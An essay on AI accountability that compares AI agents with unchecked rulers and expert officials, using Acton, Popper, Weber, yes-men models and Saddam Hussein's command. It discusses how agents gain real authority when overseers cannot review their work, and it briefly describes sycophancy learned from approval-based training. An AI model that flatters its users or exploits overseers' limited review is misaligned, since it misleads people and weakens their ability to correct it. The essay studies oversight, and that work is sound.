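# When AI systems outgrow accountability: the comparison with rulers who escape correction

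## Acton's warning and what it takes to correct power

Rulers with great power have often gone badly wrong, and one old explanation is that nobody around them could correct them, or dared to. People now hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work faster, and on more matters at once, than any person can follow. A system that nobody can check may go wrong for the same reason as an unchecked king, whatever its makers intended, and people may defer to it much as courtiers defer to a king. The comparison usually starts with a sentence that the historian Lord Acton wrote in a private letter in 1887. How far the comparison holds depends on what correction consists of, which Acton's sentence alone does not explain.

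### The letter to Creighton

John Dalberg-Acton, the first Baron Acton (1834–1902), was an English historian, a Liberal and a Catholic who had travelled to Rome to lobby against the doctrine of papal infallibility. His correspondent, Mandell Creighton, was an Anglican priest and Cambridge professor who later became Bishop of London. Creighton was publishing a long history of the papacy, and Acton had written a critical review of two of its volumes for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton himself edited. Their letters of April 1887 grew out of this slightly awkward arrangement.

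Much of the quarrel was about historical details. Creighton had described the popes of the later Middle Ages as tolerant and enlightened. Acton replied in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* that the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and that one might as well call the French Terrorists tolerant. They also differed over Sixtus IV, who authorised the Spanish Inquisition. Acton held that whoever authorises a crime shares the guilt of the person who commits it.

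Creighton and Acton disagreed about how historians should judge people in high office. Creighton thought they deserved some special consideration. Acton refused to grant popes and kings "a favourable presumption that they did no wrong". If any presumption was fair, he wrote, it ran against the holders of power and grew as their power grew, because "historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." The famous line follows: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." (Popular versions often drop "tends to", which loses the difference between the two halves.) Acton gave examples of unequal treatment. Everyone would hang Ravaillac, the obscure man who murdered Henry IV of France. Yet historians spared Elizabeth I, who, if the story was true, had asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III, who had ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish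 clan.

Creighton answered four days later and conceded a good deal, including on Sixtus IV, who he now thought "knew better". But he still argued that people in great affairs act for an institution, and that wrongdoing for its sake, though still wrong, is harder to prove than personal wrongdoing and troubles the wrongdoer's conscience less. He compared a murderer with a careless doctor whose patient would probably have died anyway. He also doubted that the powerful were as free as Acton supposed. Popes were more constrained than anyone, he wrote, and a ruler usually could not sink below a certain point with impunity.

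### Two readings of the dictum

Acton's sentence can mean two things. It can mean that power changes its holder's character, making them vainer, crueller, or more careless of others. It can also mean that power removes the people who could have noticed and stopped the holder's mistakes, even though the holder's character may not change.

These readings make different predictions. Suppose a modest, well-meaning minister gains power while the courts, newspapers and auditors around her grow strong enough to keep up. If power works on character, she gets worse anyway. If it works by removing correction, she makes mistakes as before and other people still catch them. If instead her power stays the same but the courts, newspapers and auditors are removed, the first reading gives little reason to expect a change, while on the second her mistakes accumulate.

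Acton probably meant mainly that power makes people worse. He wrote of "the general wickedness of men in authority" and called great men almost always bad, even when they had influence without authority. (That last remark also fits the possibility that bad people are better at getting power in the first place.) But the letter also gives considerable support to a second reading, that power does harm by putting rulers beyond correction. The sentence just before the dictum is about rulers whom no court can reach. According to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, Acton's idea of liberty included limits on the state's authority set by law and independent institutions. His account of the Reformation is close to a case study in failed correction. Luther, he argued, raised a just objection to the practice of indulgences in 1517. Six years later the next pope himself wanted reform, but the theologians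 in Rome refused because they thought the whole fabric of authority would crumble if the Church gave up something it had once allowed. The error could have been fixed, but it was left in place to protect the authority of the people who had made it.

The comparison with AI needs only the second reading. Whether software has anything like a character for power to spoil is a hard and disputed question. But we can investigate whether anyone can catch a system's mistakes, and that matters even if the system has no bad motives, or no motives at all. Creighton's careless doctor is in some ways a better model here than Acton's murderers. Later historians' main complaint about Acton has been that he was too fond of moral verdicts on the dead, and Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* is a well-known case against the habit. This is a serious objection to the first reading but barely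 affects the second.

### What accountability is

Acton said rulers lacked "legal responsibility". The broader modern term is accountability, a word that began in bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, follows earlier work in tracing it to the reign of William I, who required England's property holders to provide a count of what they owned. Now citizens demand accounts from rulers. Bovens complained that the word had come to cover almost anything good about government, and he proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office, professional body or journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and consequences may follow. Consequences need not follow,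 but they must be possible, or the actor is only keeping people informed.

Transparency is easy to confuse with accountability. It gives a forum material to work with, but Bovens is explicit that it is not enough. A government that publishes every contract it signs still answers to no one if no one is responsible for reading them. The same goes for a company that keeps complete logs of its AI system's actions.

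In AI research, alignment is the match between a system's goals and behaviour and what people want from it. It is a property of the system, whereas accountability is a relation between an actor and someone else, and either can exist without the other. An aligned system might do everything right while nobody could notice if it stopped, and a poorly aligned one might work under a strict overseer who catches each fault.

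Legal liability is the duty to pay damages or suffer a penalty. Courts are the least ambiguous kind of forum in Bovens's scheme, because they judge by detailed legal standards. But someone can be liable without having anything to explain, as when the law makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for a bite no matter how careful the keeper was. People can also insure against liability, whereas it is hard to insure against a parliamentary inquiry.

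Bovens also treats accountability as only one form of control. Others, such as orders, budgets and rules, steer conduct beforehand. He finds three reasons for accountability in the literature: it lets citizens control officials, curbs the abuse of power, and makes organisations learn from their mistakes. Writing about tyrants focuses on abuse, but when an unchecked AI system has no bad motive, the problem is mostly about learning from mistakes.

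### Popper's question

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political theory since Plato had been asking the wrong question, which was who should rule. The natural answer is "the best", so attention turns to selecting and training them, and the question of who checks them never comes up. Popper asked instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage", as quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*. Because he included incompetence, his question applies to well-meaning rulers as well as malicious ones.

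Popper (1988) gave the simplest form of his answer in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*. He wanted a constitution under which a majority can dismiss the government without bloodshed. He did not claim that the majority would be right, or even usually right. His earlier book, *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, went further, saying that a bad policy in a democracy, so long as people can work to change it peacefully, is preferable to submission to a tyranny, "however wise or benevolent". This is doubtful for any single policy, since a wise tyrant's vaccination programme would protect children better than a foolish parliament's. The claim is much stronger for arrangements that have to last, because nobody can count on a ruler staying wise. Popper also argued that even a benevolent dictator robs everyone else of their responsibility.

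A developer who asks only how to make an AI system good is asking Plato's question. A good answer would be very valuable, but the question leaves out what happens if the answer is wrong.

Popper anticipated the objection that ordinary people cannot judge those who know more than they do. He quoted Pericles' remark that only a few may originate a policy but everyone can judge it, and added that people who have felt the effects of a government's time in office are at least somewhat qualified to judge it. This seems right for many policies, but it depends on people being able to see the effects and trace them to their source, and having time to change course afterwards. Popper himself disliked coalition governments partly because voters could not tell which party had been responsible for what.

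### Four conditions of error correction

Popper's question concerns whole constitutions, but we can also ask a smaller version of it, which is what it takes to correct a single mistake. Four conditions must hold for that to happen.

1. Someone detects the error.
2. Someone can judge it, which means knowing enough to tell a mistake from a sound decision that merely looks odd.
3. Someone is both willing and able to act on that judgement.
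4. They act while it is still possible to undo the damage.

The first three are close to a list by the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*: establishing the facts and who was responsible, applying standards to the conduct, and having the capability to sanction it. The fourth is an addition to his list. Accountability, on the same account, basically takes place after the fact, which is sometimes too late.

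A rowing club has a treasurer and an auditor who checks the books once a year. In March the treasurer makes an honest mistake and pays a boatbuilder's £4,000 invoice twice. In December the auditor compares the bank statements with the invoices and finds two payments for one boat. She knows enough bookkeeping to rule out a deposit on a second boat. She tells the committee, whose members are willing to embarrass the treasurer and have the authority to instruct him. The boatbuilder is still in business and returns the money.

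Each condition can fail while the others hold. If the treasurer pays in cash and keeps no receipts, the auditor has no record to check. If he has moved the club's reserves into complicated derivatives, she can see every transaction but cannot tell whether any is a mistake. If he is the club's largest donor, the committee may prefer to let the matter drop. The committee matters because an auditor often cannot act alone. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste but usually cannot enforce a remedy and must leave that to parliament. If the boatbuilder went bankrupt in June, even a flawless audit in December comes too late to recover the money.

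Correction depends heavily on the weakest condition, as some invented figures show. If the club detects 90% of its errors, judges 90% of those correctly, acts on 90% of those, and does so in time for 90% of those, it corrects about 66% of its errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If any one of these figures drops to 10%, the total falls to about 7%, and perfecting the other three raises it only to 10%.

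Even an honest treasurer has good reason to want a competent auditor, because the auditor finds mistakes he would want to know about.

### AI agents and what people hand to them

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as giving answers. It is usually built around a large language model, a system that learns to produce text and computer code from enormous quantities of both. The program runs this model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, picks an action such as running a command or sending a message, receives the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or something stops it. In late 2026, companies and private users give agents access to code, company records, email accounts, logged-in browser sessions and money to spend, and sometimes permission to start and direct other agents. This is delegated power, meaning authority and access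 that people give an agent to act on their behalf. Some users approve each step, while others set a task and look only at the result.

Delegated power differs from both capability, which is what a system can do and how well, and reach, which is how many decisions, people and systems its actions touch. A mediocre system inside a popular product has more reach than a very capable one with no access to anything. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), a philosopher's account of power and AI, has a good example of why reach needs separate attention. An actor who could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one person, but that may be enough to settle the result in an evenly divided electorate.

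Lazar also asks whether a computing system can itself exercise power, or whether power always belongs to the people who run it. If the system only applies rules that people wrote, or if its designers or operators have effective control of it, the power belongs to those people. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, the system itself may be exercising power. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are already fairly clear cases of systems exercising power over their users. His test is useful even if one doubts this, because effective control is a matter of degree and the four conditions can measure how much of it is left. Lazar adds that exercising power in this sense does not make a system conscious or a moral agent.

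This makes Bovens's definition hard to apply, because it needs an actor who feels obliged to explain itself and can face consequences, and it is unclear what consequences would mean for software. The obvious candidate for the actor is the person or company that delegated the task, which fits Acton's rule about Sixtus IV that whoever authorises an act answers for it. But the actor must also be able to explain the conduct. A company that cannot work out why its agent did something can apologise and pay, but it cannot give the forum the explanation needed to judge what happened. Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many officials are involved in a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. With an AI agent, the hands may include the firm that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, the user who wrote the instructions and any other agents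 that took part.

### The argument, premise by premise

The comparison with rulers now fits into five numbered steps.

1. All agents err, whether they are people, institutions or machines.
2. Rulers with great power escape one or more of the four conditions of error correction, and their errors therefore last and accumulate.
3. An AI system whose capability and reach exceed what anyone can audit also escapes one or more of the four conditions.
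4. Human deference, the acceptance of another's judgement in place of one's own, removes some of the checks that remain.
5. Therefore oversight must grow with delegated power, or people must cap what they delegate.

Almost nobody denies the first premise, but it is weaker than it looks because it means only that the error rate is above zero. Someone can accept it and still think that a particular system errs so rarely, and so harmlessly, that the burden of checking it outweighs the benefit.

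The second premise is historical, and the conclusion does not strictly depend on it. It provides evidence that losing a condition has the expected effect, through such things as flattery and silence at court. Creighton's objection applies here. If most rulers remained more constrained than Acton allowed, the famous disasters may be a biased sample, and the lesson would be about the few who did escape constraint.

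The third premise is close to true by definition. An audit is a check of what an agent did, and why, by someone able to judge it, so a system that nobody can audit fails the first or the second condition. The dispute is about whether actual systems are in that state, and in which uses. A system's reach can put it there even when its capability helps. Suppose the rowing club's treasurer makes 200 payments a year and gets 1% of them wrong, or two errors. An AI agent that handles 200,000 payments a year for a large firm, with a tenth of that error rate, makes 200 errors. An auditor with time to examine 500 payments could check all of the treasurer's work but only one in 400 of the agent's payments. If she picked them at random, she would find one error every two years on average. The agent is much more accurate, but each of its mistakes is much less likely to be found. Software could help the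 auditor, but then someone has to be able to judge the software.

The fourth premise is about the people around the system, and Acton had a version of it. He described a papal minister, whom he identified as Charles Borromeo, who wrote to an Italian government that the pope was growing impatient for someone to kill certain exiles with a price on their heads. The evidence was public, since the letter was in print and its editor even commended it. But Borromeo had become a saint, and calling him an assassin would have hurt thousands of devout people. Acton also gave historians a list of temptations that spoil judgement, which included "authority of talents" alongside party and church. That temptation matters most for AI, because few people fear a computer program as a courtier feared a king. If they defer to one, it will mostly be because it is impressive and usually right. Such deference is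 reasonable up to a point, which makes it harder to argue against than deference based on fear.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4 only if we also assume that uncorrected errors matter enough to justify either the burden of more oversight or the loss of what a system could have done with more power. Popper would add that people should keep the ability to correct even a ruler who needs little correcting. Someone could consistently reject both claims and hold that a sufficiently good system should simply get on with its work. This is the position that defenders of the argument most need to refute.

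The conclusion leaves a choice between two remedies. Proportional oversight lets delegated power grow only as fast as the ability to check it, much as Acton's presumption against power gets heavier as power increases. A cap on delegation sets a fixed limit on what an agent may decide, however able it is. In Bovens's terms, proportional oversight relies mainly on accountability, because somebody examines the agent's conduct and can respond to it. A cap is a simpler form of control that works in advance and requires no explanation from the agent. It can therefore work even where nobody is able to judge the system, provided that somebody can tell when the system has exceeded the limit and the limit can be enforced.

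## How rulers escape correction

A royal court usually has people who could correct the ruler. Ministers see the accounts, generals know the state of the army, and some of them could delay or soften a bad order. Correction still fails if they miss a mistake, misjudge it, fail to act, or act too late. Fear is the best-known reason, but ambition and ignorance can have the same result.

### Fear and silence

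Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine diplomat, wrote in chapter 23 of *The Prince* (c. 1513) that courts are full of flatterers because people are so pleased with their own affairs that others easily deceive them. He thought a prince could protect himself only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him, but that people stop respecting a prince if everyone may tell him the truth. A ruler who invites honesty therefore loses some authority, and one who survives by looking unchallengeable may find that too great a loss.

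Machiavelli's solution was to choose a few wise advisers and let only them speak freely, and only about what the prince asks. The prince should question them about everything and be angry if he learns that one of them has held something back. This would make a few people willing to speak, but they could not raise a problem that the prince had never thought to ask about. Machiavelli's example of a ruler who asked nobody was Emperor Maximilian, who kept his plans secret until he began to carry them out. The people around him obstructed him only then, which was too late for the correction to do him much good, and he gave way and undid one day what he had done the day before.

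People who fear a ruler usually still see and understand the ruler's mistakes, but they do not act. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), called one form of this preference falsification: expressing in public a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. It does more damage than each person's silence would separately, because each silence misleads the others.

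Kuran explained this with thresholds. Suppose ten courtiers all privately think the king's war is a mistake. The first will say so regardless. The second will object only once two others have, and so will the third. The fourth needs three others, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never object. The first courtier speaks, nobody joins him, and the king sees one objector and nine apparent supporters. Now suppose the second courtier becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other objector. He joins the first, which is enough for the third, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine courtiers object, though nobody's private opinion of the war has changed. Kuran applied this reasoning to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, which surprised even people who had long disliked their governments.

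Kuran also thought that long silence damages people's judgement. If nobody publicly argues against a policy, people hear only the arguments for it, and younger people may never learn the objections. Over time, a ruler's court may go from hiding doubts about a policy to having none.

### Subordinates who report what pays

A subordinate can also hide the truth without being afraid of anyone. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that simply trying to reward good work can cause this. Robin Hanson, another economist, explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know a quantity, such as the cost of repairing a bridge. An employee can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn anything more about the true cost, she can only check his estimate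 against hers, so she pays him more the closer the two are.

This does give him a reason to work, since both estimates scatter around the truth and a careful one will tend to land nearer to hers. But it also gives him a reason to find out what she thinks. Suppose that he has picked up some idea of her view, that all the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that neither of them has anything else to go on. The report that earns him the most is then a weighted average of his own estimate and what he believes hers to be. The weight on his own estimate is

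w² / (w² + s² + b²)

where s is the typical error of his estimate, b that of hers, and w that of his guess about her view.

Suppose s is £10,000, b is £20,000 and w is £10,000. The weight on his own estimate is then one sixth. If his inspection points to £120,000 and he correctly gathers that she thinks £80,000, he will report about £87,000. If he had reported honestly, she could have combined the two figures, giving more weight to the more accurate one, and reached £112,000. Instead she has two estimates that nearly agree, and she may become more confident in a figure that his inspection contradicts.

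Knowing about the problem doesn't help her much. Even if she knows exactly how he mixes the two figures and she works backwards from his report, she cannot know how far he misread her view, and working backwards multiplies that misreading by five. She would recover his estimate with a typical error of about £51,000, which is worse than her own guess. As his idea of her view becomes more accurate, she learns less from his report, until in the limit he only repeats her opinion.

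She could also pay him a flat salary, but that would remove his reason to inspect the bridge as well as his reason to lie. Prendergast found that firms may do best to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty, and that the pressure to conform probably makes decision-making more centralised. In this model the employee detects the error and can judge it, but he is unwilling to act on what he knows because telling the boss would cost him money.

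Hanson objects that a boss in the model should hide her opinion until the report is in, but bosses surrounded by yes-men typically make their opinions clear. One of his explanations is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Managers at every level then gain from making their views known, and few gain from exposing the pretence. This is speculation, but it fits a court, where a minister looks weak if his own staff contradict him.

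Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argued against Prendergast that a well-designed contract can get a worker both to work hard and to report truthfully. If they are right, yes-men result from badly designed rewards, and an employer who wanted the truth could get it. This helps firms more than it helps rulers, because a ruler who enjoys agreement doesn't want the better contract.

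Even subordinates who neither fear punishment nor hope for promotion may distort their reports because they want a different decision. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this in 1982, and McEntire (2025), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, uses their result to explain why organisations full of intelligent people deceive themselves. For example, a governor might report on a failed harvest, on a scale from 0 for no loss to 1 for total loss. The king wants to grant tax relief that matches the loss, but the governor always wants 0.1 more. If the king believed exact figures, the governor would exaggerate, so the king cannot take them at face value. In the standard version of the model, the governor can credibly convey at most whether the loss is below or above 0.3. If he wants 0.25 more than the king does, he can convey nothing, and the king might as well ignore his reports.

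Later information limits all this. If the bridge gets repaired next spring, the bill will show whose estimate was right. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Walter Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that the real problem lies in government, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. This seems overstated. At Nokia, one of McEntire's cases, middle managers knew that the company's phone software was failing years before the collapse but sent optimistic reports anyway. The market did punish Nokia, but by then the warning was useless. Still, Block is probably right that governments get weaker and slower signals than firms do.

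The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), in the account of bureaucracy reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, observed that only officials with property of their own could risk losing their posts. Recruiting officials without property therefore increased a ruler's power, and presumably meant that fewer people would tell him he was wrong.

### Rulers without a forum

Even if everyone around a ruler keeps quiet, correction can come from outside. The press mostly detects errors, courts can judge them, and elections let people act on them by dismissing the government, which was the part Popper cared about most. A ruler who controls the newspapers and judges and holds no real elections has removed all three checks. He has to notice his own mistakes, using information from people who have reasons to hide them.

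Removing these forums also hurts the ruler. Weber argued that a constitutional king who has some public support often influences his administration more than an absolute monarch does. Public criticism helps the king control his experts, while the absolute monarch gets his information only from the officials he is trying to control. Autocrats often try to make up for this with informers and secret police. But informers also report to the ruler and have careers to protect, so he gets more reports of the same kind.

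Few rulers close every channel completely, much as Creighton argued, so the clearest evidence about unchecked rule comes from an unusually extreme case.

### Saddam Hussein's command before 2003

Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979 and lost power when an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The invaders captured a huge number of official documents, and a study for the US military combined these with interviews with dozens of captured ministers and generals. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray summarised the results in their 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Saddam's Delusions*.

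In 1982, when the war against Iran was going badly, Iraq's health minister suggested that Saddam step aside until there was peace. According to Abd al-Tawab Mullah Huwaysh, a relative of the minister who later ran Iraq's weapons industry, Saddam had the man taken away, and the next day his wife received his body in pieces. The other ministers then insisted that Saddam must stay. The story may be exaggerated, but it gave ministers who believed it a lasting reason not to challenge him.

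Saddam ordered the Military Industrial Commission, which was in charge of developing weapons, to produce weapons that its leaders knew Iraq could not build. They told him they could build them easily, and when he asked about progress, they showed him faked plans and designs. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told his interviewers that these people had lied to get money, cars and other favours. So both fear and reward encouraged them to lie. It also mattered that Saddam was not an engineer, because a competent judge of weapons designs would have seen that the drawings were fake, even if everyone in the room had been terrified.

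Saddam's mistakes about the war were partly his own. He expected France and Russia, which had commercial interests in Iraq, to prevent an invasion, and he believed that the Americans would not accept heavy casualties or go all the way to Baghdad. These beliefs were wrong but not absurd. In 1991 the American-led coalition had stopped well short of the capital, and in 1998 the United States and Britain had only bombed Iraq for four days. But he had no one who would argue that 2003 was different and keep arguing after he disagreed.

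In December 2002 the commanders of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, received a new plan to defend Baghdad by falling back through a series of rings around the city. Raad Hamdani, who commanded one of the Guard's two corps, later said he had objected and learned that the matter was closed because Saddam had already approved the plan. On 2 April 2003, two weeks into the war, Hamdani argued in Baghdad that the Americans were coming from the south through the gap near Karbala. He wanted to concentrate his forces there and destroy an important bridge over the Euphrates. The defence minister passed on a message from Saddam that the southern advance was a trick and the real attack would come from Jordan. Saddam's view prevailed, and American troops captured the bridge that day and Baghdad a week later.

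Hamdani had detected the error, could judge it, and was willing to say so, but he lacked the authority to act. He spent hours arguing when he could have been defending the bridge. He probably could not have saved the regime, because the invaders were so much stronger. The greater harm probably came earlier, in the months when Saddam could still have tried harder to avoid the war and nobody pressed him to. The war killed thousands of Iraqi soldiers and ended his rule.

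Defeated generals who talk to their captors have an obvious motive to blame the dictator and exaggerate their own foresight, and only some of what they said can be checked against the documents. Saddam also had reasons for weakening his army. He feared a coup more than an invasion, so he kept the Republican Guard out of the capital and had his commanders watched. He gave up correction in exchange for personal safety, an extreme form of Machiavelli's trade-off, and this kept him in power for more than twenty years.

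### The servant who escapes the master

Machiavelli's chapter on flatterers also warns of the opposite danger, a servant who escapes correction. A foolish prince might be well governed if he happened to entrust everything to one very prudent man, but it wouldn't last, because such a man "would in a short time take away his state from him". Economists have since turned this worry into a formal model of dictators and their viziers.

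Weber gave the best-known explanation of why this happens, and it doesn't depend on officials being treacherous. In his discussion of the power of bureaucracy, he wrote that the political master, facing the trained official, is always in "the position of a dilettante facing the expert". He said this holds whether the master is a people with the right to remove its officials, a parliament, an elected president or an absolute monarch. All of them have the right to give orders, but the official knows the files, the rules and what happened last time.

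Weber's example of expertise defeating power is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees to abolish serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. This is not a pure case, since the landowning nobility lived off serf labour and had stronger motives than professional pride. Weber added that officials try to widen their advantage through secrecy. They defend the "office secret" well beyond the cases where it is necessary, such as diplomacy, and they resist parliamentary investigations because they prefer a parliament that knows little.

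Weber did not think that experts always win. He noted that being indispensable doesn't make anyone powerful, since slaves were indispensable in slave economies, and he left open whether the power of officials was growing. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that his bureaucracy is an ideal type, a deliberately exaggerated model to compare with real administrations, and neither a description nor a recommendation. His "always" is best read as part of that exaggeration. He also described how rulers fought back by forming councils in which they used experts to keep one another in check. He said that nobody could tell in general how well this worked, and that such councils tended to disappear once governments needed quick and unambiguous decisions.

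In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled a similar idea in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In the model, a superior chooses among several projects, some of them so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. She and her subordinate each study the options and, with some probability, learn enough to judge them. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it provided that their interests overlap enough for it to be better for her than doing nothing. He has real authority exactly when he is informed and she is not.

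Suppose a minister faces 10 decisions a week and has time to study 8, and her official is informed about 90% of all decisions. He effectively decides those that he is informed about and she cannot study, which are 18% of the total. Then her department grows and she faces 200 decisions a week. She can still study only 8, so he now effectively decides about 86%. Her formal authority has not changed, and she still signs every decision. If their preferences agree four times out of five, about 35 decisions a week go the official's way when she would have chosen otherwise. She cannot tell which ones, so they fail on both detection and judgement.

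Approving is the minister's best choice given how little time she has, not a sign of weakness or laziness. Aghion and Tirole also found that closer supervision has a drawback, which weakens the case for more checking everywhere. An official who expects to be overruled has less reason to study the options, so a superior with too much to do may get a better-informed official than a superior who checks everything. The minister gives up some control in return for a subordinate who knows what he is doing.

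### Which of the two an AI system resembles

An AI system has little in common with a ruler whom nobody dares to contradict, since users tell chatbots they are wrong all the time without any risk. The companies that own these systems are more like such a ruler, because their employees may be afraid to speak up and outsiders depend on them. But that is the old problem of powerful people, who in this case own software.

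The official is a much closer match for an AI agent, which typically gathers the information, works out the options and proposes an action for a person to approve. An engineer who has forty proposed software changes to review before lunch, and time to read five properly, is in the minister's position. She has formal authority over all forty, but the agent has much of the real authority over the thirty-five she can't read properly, even though nobody intended this. Weber's officials added to their advantage by keeping secrets, but an agent doesn't need to. Even if it records everything it does, the engineer won't know what it did if the record is too long for her to read or too technical for her to follow.

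An AI system can also resemble a yes-man. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how developers who train language models to earn human approval can end up teaching them to agree with whoever is judging, because agreement often scores better than an accurate but unwelcome answer. It also cites evidence that larger models and more training of this kind can make the problem worse. This is close to Prendergast's scheme, in which the reward depends on matching the evaluator's view. One difference, which *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) stresses, is that human flattery is deliberate, while a system's agreeableness comes from its design and training. For the user, the result could be worse than dealing with either an expert or a flatterer. Like the boss who thought the bridge would cost £80,000, she may get her own guess back, but from something she has good reason to think knows more than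 she does.

The expert official can escape correction without frightening anyone, because he knows things that other people don't. In Saddam's Iraq, Hamdani knew where the Americans were, and the engineers knew that the designs were fake. Braver people, or a safe way of reporting, could in principle have got the truth to someone who could use it. But protecting dissenters achieves little when nobody else knows enough to recognise an expert's mistake.

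## When an AI system does more than anyone can check

Saddam Hussein could not have spotted the faked weapons designs however long he studied them, whereas the minister with 200 decisions a week had no time to check most of hers. Bad proposals could get past either of them. It helps to distinguish these two failures when overseeing AI systems, because a fix for one often does nothing for the other.

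### Competence and reach

An overseer has a competence gap when she cannot judge a piece of work even with plenty of time. She has a reach gap when she could judge any piece of the work but cannot look at enough of it. A test for which gap she has is whether she can find the mistake in a single flawed item when she can take as long as she likes.

More staff will narrow a reach gap, where an AI system produces more work than people have time to check, and checking a random sample will at least show how serious the problems are. Neither does much about a competence gap, where reviewers cannot understand the work, since a hundred people who cannot follow a proof will probably all miss the same error in it. Judging that work takes reviewers who know more, or waiting to see how it turns out.

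Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human overseers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. When AI researchers first discussed how to supervise very capable systems, they worried mostly about difficulty. The argument about volume is probably right for software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and a good engineer could presumably follow most of the individual changes if she had the time.

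A reach gap can turn into a competence gap, though. An engineer who reads only a fraction of the changes to a program gradually loses track of how it works, and may then struggle to judge even the changes she does read. Bodkin and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. That is one person's account, but they also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with help ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average were not significantly faster.

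### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model of this problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that matches people at most mental work.) Every task in the model has two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes for an AI agent to do the task:

difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

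Difficulty here means roughly how many things someone would have to measure to do the task well. Computing power and recorded knowledge both keep growing, so this cost keeps falling. The cost to verify is what it takes for a human expert to establish whether the agent did the task properly:

expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

Cheaper computing does not lower any of these directly. Some programming errors show up within milliseconds, but it may take years to learn whether an investment in a start-up was good. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because somebody is answerable for the undetected mistake in the meantime. An experienced investor can often tell how a deal will go without waiting for the result, but experienced people also charge more. If a specialist has twice the experience and costs three times as much, each check costs one and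 a half times what it did.

In the model, an agent takes over a task once automating it costs less than the human wage. People can afford to check the task if verifying it costs no more than the most anyone would pay for the check. The measurability gap is the share of all tasks that agents can take over, minus the share that people can afford to check.

Suppose a firm has ten equally important tasks. Agents are cheaper than people at six of them, the firm can afford to check five, and four tasks are on both lists. The measurability gap is then 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The verifiable share, the fraction of tasks that agents can take over and people can check, is 0.4. Two years later, agents are cheaper at nine tasks, including all five that the firm can check, and checking is no cheaper. The gap has grown to 0.4, while the verifiable share has risen only to 0.5.

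The measurability gap is slightly misleading, however. In the first year it is only 0.1, but agents already do two tasks out of ten cheaply that nobody can afford to check. The gap is smaller because it subtracts one task that people can check but agents cannot yet do. A firm that wants to know its exposure should count the unchecked tasks directly.

A firm might hand over such tasks anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear some of the harm. It then sets its budget for checking by its own likely losses alone. Catalini and colleagues think this makes it rational for the firm to deploy agents that nobody has verified, and they want liability rules that make firms pay for more of the damage. In the model, such rules would raise the budget and make it worth checking tasks that were previously too expensive to check.

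The supply of people who can do the checking is also a problem. In the model, a profession gains experience through study multiplied by practice, and loses a fixed percentage of it each year. If practice drops to zero, the profession gains no new experience, however hard people study. If it then loses 5% a year through retirement and forgetting, about 36% of its experience is left after twenty years. Juniors get most of their practice from routine work, which agents are likely to take over first. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They point to research by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the theory, but it will take years to find out whether it produces worse checkers. Practice in realistic simulations also counts in the model and could replace some of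 what juniors lose.

Senior people may speed up the process, because their corrections become training data for the systems that they are correcting.

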